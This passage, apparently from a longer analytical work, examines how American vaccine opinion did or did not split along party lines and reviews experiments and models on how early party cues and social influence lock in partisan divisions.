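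American campaigners also blamed thimerosal, a preservative that contains mercury, although manufacturers had removed it from most childhood vaccines by 2001 as a precaution. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., an environmental lawyer from a prominent Democratic family, had fought mercury pollution before he campaigned against thimerosal. In a 2005 magazine article, he accused federal health agencies of hiding its dangers to protect drug companies. Nader and Commoner had made much the same accusation about reactors and utilities. The actress Jenny McCarthy, who believed that vaccination had caused her son's autism, led a march in Washington in 2008 under the slogan "Green Our Vaccines".

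The places best known for vaccine refusal were also on the left. The usual example was Marin County, north of San Francisco, where 78% of voters had chosen Obama in 2008. But a county's vote doesn't show the politics of the few parents who refuse, and some groups with low vaccination rates were conservative. Measles cases rose above 600 in 2014, and Pew Research Center's *Young adults more likely to say vaccinating kids should be a parental choice* reports that health officials attributed the rise partly to an outbreak among unvaccinated Amish communities in Ohio. Orthodox Jewish communities also had outbreaks.

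Comparisons of whole states had a similar problem. McCoy (2017), in *Anti-vaccination beliefs don't follow the usual political polarization*, mentions research that found higher rates of non-medical exemptions from school vaccination rules in states that voted for Obama in 2012. Some of that difference came from the law. Mississippi and West Virginia, both conservative, allowed no such exemptions, so parents there could not get one however much they feared vaccines.

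There had long been opponents on the right too. Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* (2021) gives the example of the Natural Solutions Foundation, run by the retired general Bert Stubblebine. In Congress, Dan Burton, an Indiana Republican, gave the autism claim the most attention and invited Wakefield to testify before his committee in 2000. Some religious parents thought vaccination usurped God's authority over the body, and libertarians objected to the state having such authority. *Pure bodies, sacred authority* (Kieffer, 2023), a religious history of vaccine hesitancy, finds that sceptics on the left and right shared ideas about purity and a mother's duty to protect her child. Many of them could therefore agree about vaccines even though they disagreed about almost everything else.

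### What Gallup and Pew found

Gallup asked Americans about childhood vaccines in 2001, 2015 and 2019. Its main question, which Gizmodo quotes, was how important it is that parents get their children vaccinated. The five possible answers ranged from "extremely important" to "not at all important". Gallup also asked whether vaccines are more dangerous than the diseases they are meant to prevent. In 2019 it asked whether the government should make all parents vaccinate their children against infectious diseases like measles.

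The table compares these answers with those from other polls. The YouGov figures come from Good Authority's *How the GOP became the party of vaccine hesitancy* (2024), and the party figures for Pew's 2016 survey come from The 19th (2025). Gallup counted independents who lean towards a party as its supporters in its figures on government requirements, but not in its other figures here.

| Opinion | Poll | Republicans | Democrats |
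|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinating children is extremely or very important | Gallup, 2001 | 93% | 97% |
| | Gallup, 2015 | 82% | 88% |
| | Gallup, 2019 | 79% | 92% |
| Vaccines cause autism | YouGov, 2013 | 9% | 11% |
| The MMR vaccine is safe for healthy children | Pew, 2015 | 89% | 87% |
| Vaccines are more dangerous than the diseases | Gallup, 2019 | 13% | 7% |
| Childhood vaccination should be required | Pew, 2014 | 65% | 76% |
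| The MMR vaccine should be required for public school | Pew, 2016 | 79% | 83% |
| The government should require vaccination | Gallup, 2019 | 53% | 72% |

On vaccine safety, the parties were about as close as they were on modified food. Gallup interviewed only about 1,000 people each time, so even the six-point difference in 2019 over whether vaccines are more dangerous than the diseases they prevent could be mostly chance. In 2014, the Cultural Cognition Project similarly found that people of every political outlook it measured generally thought the risks of vaccines were low and the benefits high, and that those who disagreed were outliers in their own group.

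Americans heard much more about the case against vaccines in these years, but few came to believe it. In Gallup polls, the share who had heard a great deal or a fair amount about possible disadvantages rose from 39% in 2001 to 79% in 2019, while the share who thought vaccines were more dangerous than the diseases they prevent rose only from 6% to 11%. Gallup reported that in 2015, people who had heard a lot about disadvantages were no more likely than others to believe that vaccines cause autism.

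Two results suggest that the parties were starting to separate by 2019. Belief in the importance of vaccination fell by about the same amount in both parties between 2001 and 2015. It then recovered a little among Democrats and fell further among Republicans, widening the gap from 6 points to 13. Republicans were also less likely to reject the claim that vaccines cause autism. In 2019, 37% of them rejected it, compared with 55% of Democrats. Only 10% of Republicans believed the claim, but 53% were unsure. This uncertainty may have mattered more than the small number of believers, because people without a firm view are more likely to follow a party leader later.

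Equal totals could also have hidden differences within the parties. In Pew's 2016 survey, 44% of Black Americans, most of whom vote Democratic, saw a medium or high risk of side effects from the MMR vaccine, compared with 30% of white Americans. White Republicans may therefore have been slightly more worried than white Democrats, even though the party totals matched.

The same survey only partly supports the popular picture of vaccine refusers as affluent and health-conscious. People with higher incomes saw less risk than others and were especially strong supporters of school requirements. Among people who had used alternative medicine in place of conventional treatment, 42% saw a medium or high risk, compared with 30% of others. But when Pew asked them to weigh the benefits against the risks, they answered much as everyone else did.

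### Safety and parental choice

Many more Americans opposed compulsory vaccination than thought vaccines unsafe, and the two groups had different politics. McCoy (2018), in *The social characteristics of Americans opposed to vaccination*, compared two Pew surveys. In August 2014, 28% of respondents said vaccination should be left to parents rather than required. In February 2015, about 8% said vaccines were unsafe.

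McCoy estimated how each answer varied with ideology, after allowing for education, income, race, age, sex and whether people had children. The very conservative and the very liberal were each about one and a half times as likely as moderates to think vaccines unsafe. The very conservative were also about twice as likely as moderates to prefer parental choice, but liberals were 44% less likely and the very liberal 14% less likely.

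The finding about safety is weaker than the one about parental choice. Only about 90 of the 1,003 people in that survey called the MMR vaccine unsafe, and few of them were at the ideological extremes, so a few different answers could have changed the result. McCoy also acknowledged that earlier studies disagreed, with some finding conservatives more likely than liberals to link vaccines with autism. The finding about parental choice is based on many more people, but his method normally yields odds ratios, which overstate differences between common opinions. If a quarter of moderates favoured parental choice, doubling the odds would raise the share to 40%, not 50%.

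Pew found no party difference over requiring vaccination in the spring of 2009, so the 11-point gap of August 2014 opened during Obama's first five years or so in office. McCoy attributes the gap to conservatives' growing hostility to the federal government. In 2014, 33% of people dissatisfied with the country's direction favoured parental choice, compared with 23% of satisfied people. *Another poll shows group most likely to oppose vaccine mandates is ... young* (2015), a commentary on the conservative website Hot Air, gave nearly the same explanation, arguing that Obama's health-care law, which required most people to buy insurance, had turned Republicans against medical mandates even though they still vaccinated their own children.

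The wording of poll questions suggests that distrust of government accounted for much of what looked like partisan disagreement about vaccines. When Gallup asked in 2019 what "the government" should require, the parties differed by 19 points. Pew asked that year about requirements for public schools and mentioned the risk to other children. Only 20% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose parental choice, a gap of 8 points.

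People's beliefs about harm still influenced their views on the law. In *How Misinformed Vaccine Beliefs Affect Policy Views*, the Annenberg Public Policy Center reports a survey of 1,938 adults in which mistaken beliefs about vaccines predicted opposition to pro-vaccination policies better than party, education or religion did. Safety doubts were rare and spread across both parties, but people who held them were likely to oppose mandates. Many opponents of mandates had no such doubts.

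### Republicans against Republicans on HPV

The first major dispute over vaccine mandates in this period concerned the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that causes most cervical cancer. The Food and Drug Administration licensed it for girls and young women in June 2006. *HPV Vaccination Mandates* (Colgrove, Abiola and Mello, 2010) reports that 24 states had bills in 2006 and 2007 to require the vaccine for school attendance. Only two bills became law, partly because the vaccine was new and the virus was sexually transmitted.

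The best-known attempt at a mandate came from Rick Perry, the conservative Republican governor of Texas, who ordered in February 2007 that girls entering sixth grade, at about 11, receive the HPV vaccine. The state's attorney general ruled the order unenforceable, and the Republican-controlled legislature blocked it that spring. Reporters discovered that a lobbyist for Merck, the vaccine's manufacturer, had been Perry's chief of staff, and Merck soon stopped lobbying for mandates.

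Both sides had reasons to object. According to *How Did We Get Here*, religious groups worried that the HPV vaccine would undermine the teaching of abstinence, and others distrusted drug companies, preferred natural healing or opposed state power. Politicians did not divide neatly by party either. In Virginia, a Republican legislature passed a mandate and a Democratic governor signed it, though parents could easily opt out. New Mexico's legislature also passed a mandate, but its Democratic governor vetoed it.

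The dispute returned in the 2011 campaign for the Republican presidential nomination, when Representative Michele Bachmann of Minnesota attacked Perry for his order. She then repeated a woman's claim that the vaccine had left her daughter mentally disabled. The American Academy of Pediatrics condemned the statement, according to the law article *Sex, Science, and the Age of Anxiety*.

Bachmann had gone from opposing a mandate to claiming the vaccine was dangerous, in front of the Republican voters most likely to be paying attention. If one prominent early statement were enough to give a party ownership of a risk, Republicans should have become noticeably more afraid of vaccines. In YouGov's poll two years later, they were no more likely than Democrats to think vaccines caused autism. The poll had no question about the HPV vaccine, so it cannot rule out a narrower effect. Perry was also a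 Republican, so Republicans who opposed his order were opposing a governor of their own party. In these years, researchers using invented advocates found that the choice of advocate could divide people over the HPV vaccine, but the real advocates were not split by party.

### The flu vaccine and the party in power

Partisan signals were clearer during the 2009 influenza pandemic. The Obama administration bought and promoted the new vaccine, and the broadcasters Glenn Beck and Rush Limbaugh campaigned against it. The political scientist Matthew Baum, whose work Good Authority summarises, described a concerted effort by conservative media personalities. Bill Maher, a liberal comedian, was one of the loudest critics on the left, but he had no comparable group of allies.

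According to Good Authority, Masha Krupenkin found that the party more sceptical of vaccines changed with the presidency. Under George W. Bush, when the government was preparing for a possible smallpox attack, Democrats were more sceptical of the smallpox vaccine than Republicans. Under Obama, Republicans were more sceptical of the flu and MMR vaccines. Lasting differences in values are hard to reconcile with this reversal, since neither party's values changed much when it lost the presidency.

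Krupenkin's result for the MMR vaccine is hard to reconcile with the Pew survey of February 2015, in which slightly more Republicans than Democrats called it safe. Any effect of Obama's presidency on views of this older vaccine must have been small or depended on the question asked. The flu vaccine was new and came from the administration in power, while most parents already knew the MMR vaccine from their own doctor. Conservative broadcasters seem to have raised doubts about the flu vaccine without much affecting trust in the MMR vaccine.

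### Trump as an early speaker

Donald Trump began publicly saying that vaccines cause autism well before he was a major politician. In 2012 he complained on Twitter and on television about doctors giving small children "massive" combined doses, and he repeated the claim in 2014. In a Republican debate in September 2015 he said that he favoured vaccines but wanted children to receive them in smaller doses over a longer time. Ben Carson, a retired neurosurgeon and another candidate, said that studies had found no link with autism, though he also thought doctors gave the shots too close together.

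Trump met opponents of vaccines during the 2016 campaign and, as president-elect, reportedly asked Kennedy to lead a commission on vaccine safety, but no commission followed. Pew carried out its 2016 survey in May and June, just after Trump secured the nomination. Republicans viewed the MMR vaccine as favourably as Democrats did, and supporters of the two parties held about the same views on requiring it for school attendance.

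This is good evidence that repetition by a famous person was not enough, but a limited test of what a party leader could do. Trump led no party when he made most of these statements, and few people chose a candidate because of them. Carson had contradicted him on the same stage. Democrats were no more consistent in the early years. During the 2008 campaign, the Republican nominee, John McCain, said there was strong evidence connecting the preservative with autism, and Obama called the science inconclusive. Before 2015, neither party gave voters much guidance on vaccines.

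Neither US party's politicians had much to gain by taking up fears about vaccines, because about one American in ten thought vaccines unsafe and no major industry or union benefited from people refusing them. By contrast, when the Swedish Centre Party came out against nuclear power, a large part of the electorate already agreed or soon would.

### Disneyland and the quarrel over blame

In December 2014 measles began to spread from Disneyland in California, and about 130 Californians caught it. The state let parents refuse the vaccines required for school because of personal beliefs. Richard Pan, a paediatrician and Democratic legislator, had won a reform in 2012 that required them to speak to a medical professional first. *Convergence on Coercion*, a comparison of vaccine mandates in several countries, describes how Renee DiResta, a parent and activist, had asked politicians to tighten the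 rules before the outbreak and found no interest. After the outbreak, she and others formed a coalition to end the exemption.

Pan's new bill, SB 277, did so. Kennedy, the best-known Democratic opponent of vaccines, travelled to Sacramento to campaign against it. Governor Jerry Brown, who had run for president in 1980 as an opponent of nuclear power, signed it in June 2015, giving a Democratic state rules as strict as those of Mississippi and West Virginia. The bill gave Democrats a reputation for requiring vaccination, which could make refusal look more Republican, whatever ordinary Republicans thought about vaccine safety.

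Two Republicans preparing to run for president also commented on vaccination in February 2015. Chris Christie, the governor of New Jersey, said parents should have "some measure of choice", according to NextDraft's *Parental Misguidance Suggested*. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky, a doctor, combined the libertarian case against mandates with a claim about danger, defending voluntary vaccination and speaking of children who had developed "profound mental disorders" after being vaccinated.

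Journalists then argued over which side was to blame for the outbreak. The Federalist's *The Orwellian Campaign To Project Anti-Vaccination Onto Republicans* criticized *The New York Times* for linking vaccine refusal to liberal parents in Marin County on a Saturday and to Republicans the next Tuesday. It attributed the movement almost entirely to the affluent left and named Kennedy as a leader. On MSNBC, Chris Matthews described opponents of vaccines as evangelical parents who homeschooled their children. His guest Howard Dean, a former chairman of the Democratic Party, pointed out that some were on the left.

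*Anti-Science Views Are a Bipartisan Problem* (2015) rejected both descriptions. It argued that an anti-scientific belief becomes political when a party puts it on its agenda, and that neither party had done so with doubts about vaccines or genetically modified food. It added that this could change if either doubt gained a distinct political constituency.

The quarrel is good evidence that vaccine doubt was not yet firmly tied to either political side. Both sides had real examples, and each wanted the other to own the doubt. It is weaker evidence about the public, because most people did not read these articles. Pew found that 25% of Americans followed news of the outbreak and the vaccine debate very closely, and that partisan differences in attention were much smaller than for news about the Islamic State. Pew had also measured the partisan gap over mandates the previous August, before the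 quarrel, so Paul and Christie were speaking to an opinion that Republicans had already begun to hold.

### Refusal as a civil right

Vaccine opponents were meanwhile changing their argument. *Facebook Pages, the "Disneyland" Measles Outbreak, and Promotion of Vaccine Refusal as a Civil Right* (Broniatowski, Jamison and colleagues, 2020) examined more than 250,000 posts from October 2009 to October 2019 on 204 Facebook pages that opposed vaccination. It sorted the pages by theme, and a page could have several. Civil liberties was a theme on 90 pages, vaccine safety on 90, conspiracy theories on 61, alternative medicine on 16 and morality on 7.

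Activity on pages that promoted vaccine choice as a civil liberty increased at three points:

- In January 2015, during the Disneyland outbreak, posts increased across the pages as a whole, and arguments about civil liberties became widespread.
- In April 2016 the release of *Vaxxed*, a film directed by Wakefield, brought another increase, mainly on pages about civil liberties. Much of the new material advertised the film, and the share of posts about liberty itself fell for a time.
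- In January 2019, as measles returned, the increase was greatest on pages named after American states, such as "Michigan for Vaccine Choice". Many posts urged people to oppose particular bills or attend rallies.

Over the decade, the share of posts about safety fell fairly steadily (its rank correlation with time was −0.61, where −1 would be an unbroken decline). The share about civil liberties rose less steadily (0.33). The pages also became more alike, and those devoted to safety ended up discussing it no more than the others did. Broniatowski, quoted in George Washington University's *Vaccine Opposition Online Uniting Around 'Civil Liberties' Argument* (2020), said that the new argument let opponents "sidestep the science" and debate values instead.

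Even parents who thought vaccines were safe could agree with that argument, so it could reach many more people. It also suited the right better than Kennedy's attack on drug companies had. The Nautilus Institute's *Of Virality and Viruses* describes activists with a left-wing reputation who deliberately changed their message to appeal to libertarians.

Because the Facebook study counted posts rather than people and did not measure anyone's party, it can't show whether Republicans joined the movement or existing members learned to speak like Republicans. The researchers suggested that members increasingly opposed vaccination on principle rather than from fear of harm. But campaigners fighting a bill have good reason to talk about rights whatever their private motive, and the state pages of 2019 still discussed safety. Republicans had also become more attached to parental choice before the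 first large increase in January 2015, which suggests that activists were taking advantage of a partisan difference they had not created.

By 2019 state legislatures were more clearly divided over vaccine exemptions than voters were over vaccine safety. New York, Maine and Washington, all under Democratic control, tightened their rules that year. Morning Consult's *As States Rethink Vaccine Laws, Support for Mandatory Shots Lowest With Young Adults* reported that some Republican lawmakers resisted such changes, which they saw as government interference. Trump still supported vaccination itself, saying in April, when asked about the measles outbreak, that children "have to get the shots".

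## Tests of whether early speakers decide, 2003–2026

Michele Bachmann and Donald Trump told Republican voters that vaccines could harm children, yet Republicans continued to trust vaccines about as much as Democrats did. In Sweden, Conservative and Liberal supporters changed their minds about reactors within six months after their leaders argued for nuclear power. Each of these events happened only once, so nobody can know what a different speaker would have achieved. Since 2003, researchers have used experiments to address this problem. Some kept an argument the same and changed who appeared to make it. Others put the same question to several separate groups and checked whether the same party took the same side each time.

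### Changing the messenger

The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen, in *Party Over Policy* (2003), tested whether a party's endorsement could outweigh its supporters' own values. In his first experiment, 48 liberal and 31 conservative students read what looked like a newspaper report on a state welfare proposal. One version of the proposal paid a family with one child almost $800 a month, plus food stamps, housing subsidies and college tuition. The other paid $250 a month and stopped after a year and a half. No real American programme was more generous than the first or harsher than the second. Half the students also read that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the proposal, and the other half read the reverse.

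On a seven-point scale, liberals gave the proposal an average of 5.5 if Democrats supported it and 3.2 if Democrats opposed it. Conservatives gave it 5.5 if Republicans supported it and 2.7 if they opposed it. Whether the proposal was generous or harsh had no direct effect on either group's ratings.

Further experiments showed that the students had preferences of their own. Liberals who were not told the parties' positions rated the generous version 4.8 and the harsh one 3.3. When the report named the parties, liberals rated the harsh version 5.0 if Democrats supported it and the generous one 3.2 if Republicans did. Conservatives reversed their preferences in the same way. Liberals who considered themselves knowledgeable about welfare followed their party as much as other liberals did.

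A party label can therefore reverse a preference that comes from people's values, at least among students Cohen selected for their strong partisanship. But these students learned the position of a party whose members already agreed. An early speaker has to persuade the party's other leaders before voters see anything like 95% agreement. In 2011, for example, Bachmann's audience saw a party divided over the HPV vaccine.

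The students also denied that their party had influenced them. When asked how much each factor had contributed to their opinion, they rated the details of the proposal 5.7 out of 7, their own philosophy of government 5.9, and the beliefs of typical Democrats or Republicans 3.3. If people are generally this unaware of such influence, surveys that ask why someone fears a technology will make values and facts look more important than they are.

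Policy details had more influence in a recent study by Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London. According to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), people given clear information about a policy relied less on party cues, but encouraging people to think harder about politics made no measurable difference. Cohen's students had also read detailed proposals, so information does not always have this effect.

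Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2010), in *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?*, replaced party labels with individual speakers and asked about danger as well as policy. In 2007 they surveyed 1,538 American adults whose cultural worldviews they had already measured. One group answered questions about the vaccine straight away. A second group first read one argument for vaccinating all girls and one against. A third group read the same arguments with a photograph of an invented professor above each. The professors' book titles, such as *The War on American Manhood*, made their values obvious. The researchers paired professors with arguments at random.

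The table gives estimated risk perception on a four-point scale for two groups. Hierarchical individualists accept differences in rank and dislike interference with personal choice, and egalitarian communitarians hold the opposite views.

| What people read | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Arguments without named speakers | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
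| Each group's kind of professor takes the expected side | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| The same professors swap sides | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |

Values affected opinion even without a recognisable speaker, since reading the arguments alone widened the gap from 0.16 to 0.57. With the professors on the expected sides, the gap was about five times as wide as when they swapped sides. Swapping them closed the gap but did not make egalitarians the more worried group, whereas Cohen's party labels reversed his students' preferences. One unfamiliar professor is a much weaker signal than nearly all of a party's members in Congress. The figures for the professors are also estimates for the most extreme pairings, from a statistical model that explained only 7% of the variation in perceived risk.

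The Cultural Cognition Project compares the real-world reception of the HPV vaccine with that of the vaccine against hepatitis B, another virus that can spread through sex. The recommendation to vaccinate all children against hepatitis B caused no controversy, and most states adopted it. While legislatures fought over the HPV vaccine, the national hepatitis B vaccination rate stayed above 90%. Americans had the same range of values in both cases, so values alone can't explain why only the HPV vaccine became controversial. However, hepatitis B also spreads through blood, and doctors give that vaccine to babies of both sexes, so it gives parents less reason to think about teenage sex.

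### Following one side or rejecting the other

Cohen told his students where both parties stood, so his results do not show whether they were following their own party or rejecting the other one. The difference matters because, if people reject whatever the other party supports, the first party to take a position also pushes its opponents towards the opposite one.

The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula argued in *Party Cues in the News* (2021) that Republicans became more sceptical about climate change partly in reaction to Democratic leaders, whose statements were prominent in American news coverage and tended to come before changes in Republican opinion. This timing is evidence against the idea that politicians were only repeating what voters already thought. It is weaker evidence that the statements caused the scepticism, because conservative organisations were also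 attacking climate science in those years.

In *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions*, Nettasinghe, Percus and Lerman (2025) used a mathematical model to work out when such a reaction would split the parties. Each simulated person moves towards the choices of their own party's supporters, with strength α, and away from those of the other party's supporters, with strength β. In the simplest version, everyone can see everyone else's choice, and each choice starts with the same share of support in both parties. If the parties are the same size and α is greater than β, both end up adopting whichever choice was more popular at the start. If β is greater than α, they can't reach a lasting agreement.

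If the parties differ enough in size, they split even when attraction is stronger than dislike. The larger party adopts the choice that was more popular at first, and the smaller party adopts the other. The split occurs when the ratio of the larger party's size to the smaller's exceeds both α/β and β/α. For example, if attraction is a quarter stronger than dislike, a party with 56% of the population is large enough. In this model, dislike of the larger party leads supporters of the smaller one to take a position that had no special appeal to them.

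These results follow from assumptions about how people react, and several real cases do not fit the assumptions. European conservatives joined the Greens in opposing modified crops, and Austrian left-wing groups joined conservationists whom they distrusted. Dislike of the other side may matter most once people see a position as that side's.

### The same issues in ten worlds

*Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) reports the most direct test of whether the order of speakers decides which party takes which side. In an opinion cascade, each person's answer influences the people who answer later. The researchers tested whether the same issue could produce cascades in opposite directions.

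The researchers recruited 4,581 people online, in equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, for two experiments. In each experiment, they randomly assigned participants to ten groups, which they called worlds. In the first, 2,271 people said whether they agreed with 20 statements about possible future controversies, including robot lawyers, the use of genetic information and a ban on cryptocurrencies. The researchers had tested the statements beforehand to find ones on which people had few existing opinions and the parties differed little.

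In two of the ten worlds, people answered without knowing what anyone else thought. In the other eight, they saw which party's supporters had been more likely to agree so far, but not by how much. A statement appeared in blue if Democrats had been more likely to agree, in red if Republicans had, and in purple if there was no difference. Each answer updated what the next person in that world saw. Participants did not know that other worlds existed.

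In the two worlds without this information, the parties did not differ significantly on any statement. The average gap between them was about 10 percentage points among people who identified strongly with their party and 8 points among others. In the eight worlds with the information, these gaps were 29 and 21 points.

These gaps came from a modest effect on individuals. In the worlds with information, 62% of answers matched the majority of earlier participants from the same party, compared with 51% in the worlds without it. Most people apparently gave the answer they would have given anyway, but those who did follow their party influenced what later participants saw, and this was enough to divide the parties.

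The direction of the party split varied between worlds. In one world, most Democrats supported a statement about students' character and most Republicans opposed it, while in four others the parties took the opposite sides. On genetic information, Democrats were in favour and Republicans against in two worlds, and the parties swapped sides in two others. Macy and colleagues report that 13 of the 20 statements drew more agreement from Democrats in at least one world and more from Republicans in at least one other.

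That count apparently leaves out small reversals. Across all pairs of the eight worlds, the party more likely to agree differed in 49% of comparisons, about what coin tosses would produce. If only 13 statements had ever changed sides, the average could not have exceeded 37%, because a single statement can differ in at most 16 of the 28 pairs (if the worlds split four against four). In 20% of comparisons, the majorities of both parties had switched.

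Answers in the worlds without information measure a statement's inherent appeal to each party's supporters, before they learn what others think. Inherent appeal was a poor predictor of which party supported a statement in the other eight worlds (correlation 0.18), though it should have predicted this if values decided the outcome. The partisan gap among the first ten people to answer in a world was a much better predictor of the gap among everyone who followed (0.67). It predicted the answers of people who came after the first hundred almost as well (0.65).

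Elsewhere in the paper, Macy and colleagues give the correlation for inherent appeal as 0.43, without explaining the difference. The first ten answers were the better predictor with either figure, but the choice affects the estimate of how much values mattered. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that the other accounts for. Inherent appeal therefore accounts for either 3% or 18% of the variation in the final gaps, and the first ten answers account for 45%.

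Chance also determined which opinions went together. People who agreed with a statement about foreign taxes were more likely to agree with seven other statements in some worlds and less likely to agree with them in others. On average, the relationships between pairs of statements in one world explained only 3% of the variation in those relationships in another. An observer who saw only one world could have invented an ideology to explain its combinations of opinions, but that ideology would not have fit the combinations in another world.

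The second experiment was a game in which 2,310 people competed for $100 by predicting which party would be more likely to agree with each statement. They saw the same information about earlier answers, then chose the most plausible explanation for their party's position: its ideology, its history or the position's popularity. After making a prediction, they gave their own opinion. The researchers expected the game to make people pay more attention to earlier answers, but they paid less. In the worlds with information, 38% of predictions went against earlier answers, and 88% of people made at least one such prediction.

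The game made inherent appeal the better predictor, as the table shows.

| Correlation with the final partisan gap | Survey | Prediction game |
|---|---|---|
| Gap among the first ten people to answer | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Gap in worlds without information | 0.18 or 0.43 | 0.69 |

Macy and colleagues think that asking for an explanation drew people's attention away from earlier answers and towards why a party might hold a position. They conclude that the outcome depends on whether social influence is stronger than inherent appeal. The comparison gives reason not to treat the survey result as a general law, because the first few people influenced later answers strongly in the survey and much less in the game, even though both used the same statements and gave the same information about earlier answers. The game may be closer to a real dispute in one respect, since journalists and campaigners constantly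 explain why a party holds its position.

### When the less likely side can keep a position

Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The marginal majority effect*, worked out a condition under which an early lead can last even though it goes against people's inherent preferences. In their simple starting case, many people choose in turn between options A and B. B has more inherent appeal, but each person is more likely to choose A the larger the share of earlier people who chose it. Lock-in is a lasting majority for A.

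An early lead for A usually disappears if people follow the crowd only partly. Suppose 80% of people so far have chosen A, and this leads 60% of the next people to choose it. A's share then starts falling towards 60%. As it falls, new people become less likely to choose A, so the share keeps falling until it matches the rate at which they choose it. A can keep a majority only if, at some share above 50%, new people choose A at a rate higher than that share.

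This can happen when people's behaviour changes suddenly as A takes the lead. Some people respond to which option is ahead, however narrow the lead, perhaps because following the majority is a simple rule when they are unsure. The marginal majority effect, M, is the jump in the probability of choosing A as A moves from just behind B to just ahead. The difference in inherent appeal, d, is the probability of choosing B minus the probability of choosing A when they are tied.

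The condition follows from these definitions. At a tie, the probability of choosing A is (1 − d)/2. Half of the jump lies above this point, so once A is just ahead, its probability is (1 − d + M)/2. That is more than one half whenever M is greater than d. Since greater popularity never makes people less likely to choose A, each new person will then choose it with a probability above one half for as long as it stays ahead. Lock-in is therefore possible if M > d, and its probability is at least

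$$\frac{2(M-d)(1-d)}{(1-d)(1-d+M)+2M}$$

If M = 0.2 and d = 0.1, people choose A with probability 45% at a tie, 55% when it is just ahead and 35% when it is just behind. The numerator of the fraction is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 and the denominator is 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.4 = 1.39, so the probability of lock-in is at least 0.18/1.39, or about 13%.

This is a minimum because the proof assumes the worst case for A, that nobody chooses it again once it falls behind, so A can win only by always staying level or ahead. In practice it can fall behind and recover. If people respond only to which option is ahead, and choose A with probability 35% whenever it is behind, A's exact probability of winning in this example is about 24%. B still wins about three times out of four, so inherent appeal makes an outcome more likely without guaranteeing it.

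The condition can't be met if the difference in inherent appeal, d, is above 0.5. Probabilities can't be negative, so M and d can't add up to more than 1, which keeps M below d. Lock-in can also occur without a jump, but influence that grows smoothly with popularity usually has to be very strong. With d = 0.2 and a standard smooth curve, A can keep a majority only if influence is so strong that nearly everyone ends up choosing the same option. With a jump, a majority of 55% or 60% can last.

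The two-party version needs different definitions because it compares the parties' support for a statement, rather than testing whether most people support it. Party A is now the party whose supporters are inherently less likely to agree with the statement. Lock-in occurs when they end up more likely to agree than party B's supporters. The difference in inherent appeal, d, is the share of party B's supporters who agree without any information about others, minus the same share for party A.

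To find M, the researchers measure how much agreement changes among each party's supporters when the information switches from "party B is more likely to agree" to "party A is more likely to agree". They subtract party B's change from party A's and halve the result. Suppose that, without information, 50% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans agree with a statement, so d is 0.1. If switching the label from Democratic to Republican raises agreement among Republicans by 20 points and lowers it among Democrats by 20, M is 0.2. Under the Republican label, 50% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats agree, so the label matches the answers and lasts. Under the Democratic label, 60% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans agree, so that label lasts too.

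M therefore combines the effects of following one's own party and rejecting the other. If Democrats had ignored the label in this example, M would have been 0.1, no greater than d, so the condition for lock-in would not have been met. Dislike of the other party can make an unlikely division possible even when attraction to one's own party is too weak to do so.

Gelastopoulos and colleagues tested the condition on three experiments, including Macy's survey. In another, by Arnout van de Rijt, people chose between pairs of paintings, songs and other things after seeing how many earlier participants had chosen each. For each of seven questions, he gave the less attractive option a false lead of about 110 to 10 in one world. That option lost its majority every time. The third experiment, by Vincenz Frey and van de Rijt, showed people the counts of earlier answers to 30 quiz questions. Lock-in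 occurred on only some of these questions.

Across the three experiments, lock-in occurred in at least one world for 28 of the 29 questions where M exceeded d, and for five of the 26 where it did not. The condition guarantees only that lock-in is possible when M exceeds d and does not cover other cases, so it predicted lock-in better than the theory required. Lock-in occurred in 103 of 280 individual worlds when the condition held, where the formula had implied at least 32, and in 8 of 249 when it did not. The formula is only approximate for the two-party experiment, because it assumes that Democrats and Republicans took turns to answer, when they actually answered in random order.

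These results partly reflect a generous definition of lock-in, which counts any final lead for the less likely option. Each world in Macy's survey had about 115 supporters of each party. If Democrats were inherently five percentage points more likely to agree with a statement, Republicans would still lead by chance in about one world in five, even without any influence. The probability of a Republican lead in at least one of eight worlds would be almost nine in ten. By this definition, lock-in occurred for 19 of Macy's 20 statements, whereas Macy and colleagues counted 13 as changing sides.

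Chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The partisan gap on a statement differed by an average of 28 points between two of Macy's worlds with information, far more than chance alone would produce. Comparing M with d also explained lock-in better than d alone did, especially when d was between 0.2 and 0.35. However, the researchers mostly used the same answers to measure M and to check for lock-in. Using separate data for each gave similar results, but they describe this support as moderate.

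### From experiments to real disputes

Macy and colleagues chose statements with little inherent appeal to either party, which made it easier for early answers to influence later ones. Changing sides on 13 of 20 such statements does not mean that the parties could have swapped sides on the same share of real issues. The researchers accept that strong religious, cultural and ideological commitments influence opinion on issues such as abortion.

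Inherent appeal may also grow as people learn about an issue. In the HPV experiment, two short arguments without named speakers more than tripled the gap between people with opposing values. Macy's participants read one statement and answered it. A years-long public dispute gives people many more arguments to compare with their values, so d could be small when the first speakers appear and much larger by the time most people pay attention.

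The coloured labels gave early answers an unusual advantage. They showed which party was more likely to agree but not by how much, so answers that went against a label did not weaken it until they reversed the lead. Macy and colleagues used this design deliberately. An earlier experiment on music downloads, Music Lab, had shown people how popular each song was, and van de Rijt later found that its separate worlds were growing more alike. Macy's worlds did not, though the researchers could not rule out that they would have if the experiment had continued.

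They defend the label as realistic, because people more easily learn which party supports something than how many of its members do. That seems right once the parties have taken clear positions, but it describes the start of a dispute less well. Participants saw a single accurate label unless the parties were exactly tied, while Americans who followed the dispute over genetically modified food could find prominent Democrats on both sides.

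Sweden came closer to the conditions of the experiment. Centre and Social Democratic supporters held very similar views of nuclear power until both parties had taken a position, so the difference in inherent appeal was probably small. American Republicans and Democrats were equally close on vaccine safety in 2015, but neither party had given its voters a clear signal, and no comparable gap opened over the next few years. A small difference in inherent appeal seems to allow either outcome but not to be enough to start a division.

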